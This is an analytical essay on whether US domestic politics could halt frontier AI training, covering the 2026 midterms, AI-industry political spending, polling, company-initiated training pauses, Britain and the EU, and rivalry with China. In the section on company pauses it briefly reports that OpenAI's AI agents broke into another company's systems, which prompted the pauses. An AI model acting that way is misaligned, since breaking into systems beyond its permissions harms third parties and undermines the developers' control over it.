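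AI was a prominent issue in several races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key contests. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in those elections, so it is hard to tell how many of these wins they owed to AI as an issue.

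The industry's money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least 54 million dollars on candidates who favour light regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than 63 million on candidates who want stricter rules. Barnett's expectation that AI companies will lobby against restraint therefore needs qualifying, although stricter rules fall far short of a halt.

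NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record look better than it is. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI political funds lost, though the two reports may be counting different groups of candidates. In South Carolina, a fund closely linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

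Campaign spending also did not guarantee that a politician would side with donors. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed.

Neither party is united on AI. Democrats range from Sanders's allies, who want a pause, to Jimmy Panetta of California, who stresses innovation and competitiveness. Republicans include Trump and his advisers but also Senator Josh Hawley, who has sponsored a bill with a Democrat to make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI, and some of their incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel because it would take over part of their work.

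### What the polls asked

Polls on AI can seem to contradict each other, mostly because they ask about different things.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm than good | Two-thirds said more harm |
| Exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% said yes |
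| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | The most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% named AI and data centres |
| Gallup, 2026 | How AI and data centres rank among 11 issues | Tenth, ahead of climate change |

A voter can call AI a major factor and still care much more about the cost of living. The second question also combines AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of human extinction could give the same answer.

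None of these four polls included a question about whether the government should stop companies from training more capable models, whereas the Swedish poll of 1965 measured support for acquiring nuclear weapons, the decision the government faced. The American results show that the public distrusts AI and would probably tolerate strict rules. They are much weaker evidence that voters would support a halt, or would keep supporting one if they lost jobs or a service they use every day because of it. Opinion can also change quickly, as it did in Malmö.

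Worry about AI crosses party lines. According to the Cato Institute, 58 per cent of voters in Ohio, 56 per cent in Texas and 55 per cent in Mississippi expected AI to hurt society. These states usually vote Republican, so Republican politicians have a reason to listen. But people who called AI an important factor in their vote were more likely to vote for Democrats, which may lead Republican leaders to treat it as a Democratic issue.

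### Pauses that companies chose

The clearest interruptions of AI development in 2026 came from the companies themselves. In August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

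No legislature, court or regulator ordered these pauses. The companies may have wanted to avoid stricter laws, but they decided when to stop and will decide when to start again. OpenAI can resume without outside approval, whereas Swedish officers who wanted to resume preparations after 1966 would have had to persuade the government to pay for them.

A company can also change its rules quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

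Employees may be the nearest equivalent to the Swedish party's women's federation, because they can put pressure on decision-makers without waiting for a law. In July 2026, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The pauses followed within weeks, but security incidents seem to explain them better. In a similarly titled essay in September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation.

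There is better evidence that employees influenced a political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He backed out amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from employees, after the fund helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Refusing to train a model would be a much bigger step. Enough employees acting together could stop a training run, but they would risk their jobs, and a competitor might hire the people who wanted to continue.

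### Britain and the European Union

Tsebelis counts Britain as having a single veto player when one party controls the government. A British cabinet with a secure majority in the House of Commons could, within a few weeks, pass a law against training certain models. It could fund a national AI project just as quickly, much as Attlee's government approved the bomb. Even so, the British government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no bill on the most capable models.

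The European Union has many more veto players. The European Commission has to propose a law, and then the European Parliament and most member governments have to approve it. The EU still passed its AI Act, and in July 2026 it postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many veto players make change harder only when they disagree, and enough of them wanted the delay, so the Act was easier to weaken than the simplest reading of Tsebelis would suggest.

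A halt in Britain or the EU would have less effect on the most capable systems, because American and Chinese companies build most of them.

### How domestic politics could halt a push

A domestic halt is most plausible after a serious and highly visible accident, such as a long power outage caused by an AI system. Most voters already expect AI to do more harm than good. Congress has bills ready, some with sponsors from both parties, and Republicans who had resisted regulation would have to explain why.

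Congress could add an emergency power over AI training to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, because he could more easily veto a separate bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House. With the emergency power in place, an official could stop the largest training runs by sending orders to a few companies.

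The pauses of 2026 suggest that developers can interrupt important training for weeks without going out of business, so politicians would find it harder to believe a company that called any halt impossible. Political spending may also matter less than companies hope. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who expects members of Congress to fear voters more than money from the industry's supporters.

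A halt would probably be easier to impose early. Barnett considers the political influence of AI companies reversible but thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. He notes that companies and investors are already spending heavily on the assumption that models will keep improving. The more jobs, pensions and public services depend on that assumption, the more voters a halt would hurt.

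This argument is weakest on how long a halt would last. An accident could produce a strong majority that lasts a few months, whereas Sweden postponed its decision on the bomb from 1956 until it signed the NPT in 1968. A temporary emergency order might expire before anyone had solved the problem that led to it.

### Why rivalry with China might override it

Trump has described AI as a race that either the United States or China will win. If most members of Congress believe this, they can support audits and incident reports while rejecting a halt, because only a halt would clearly let China catch up. Even an accident might not change their minds, because they could argue that the United States needs better AI to defend itself, especially if the accident began as a foreign attack.

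American nuclear history supports this view better than the Swedish case does. The United States began building its first bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one, but it kept going after Germany surrendered. By then the project had enough money, people and purpose to continue without that rival.

Voters might not enforce a promise to hold back. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. They also stress that a country's intentions can change with its leaders. China's government could therefore expect the next American president to abandon a pause, unless Congress had made it law.

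The American government has not always put the AI race with China first. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government that lets its main rival buy chips for commercial reasons might also slow its own companies for political reasons. But Congress reacted by trying to restrict China's access to chips, which members of both parties found much easier to support than limits on American training.

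Rivalry could help restraint if the American and Chinese governments feared the same accident. Barnett thinks an agreement could be built around the two countries because they dominate AI development, but he warns that it will become harder if others catch up. In Tsebelis's terms, each new leading country would add a veto player. Domestic veto players would still matter, since the US Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority.

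Over the next two years, rivalry with China seems more likely to prevent a complete American halt than domestic opposition is to force one. The president opposes even modest limits, his opponents lack the votes to override him, and no poll has shown that voters want to stop while China continues. Domestic politics is more likely to produce compulsory audits, slower construction of data centres and perhaps an emergency power to stop a particular model. A future president could use that power with the agreement of far fewer people than Congress would need to impose a halt today.
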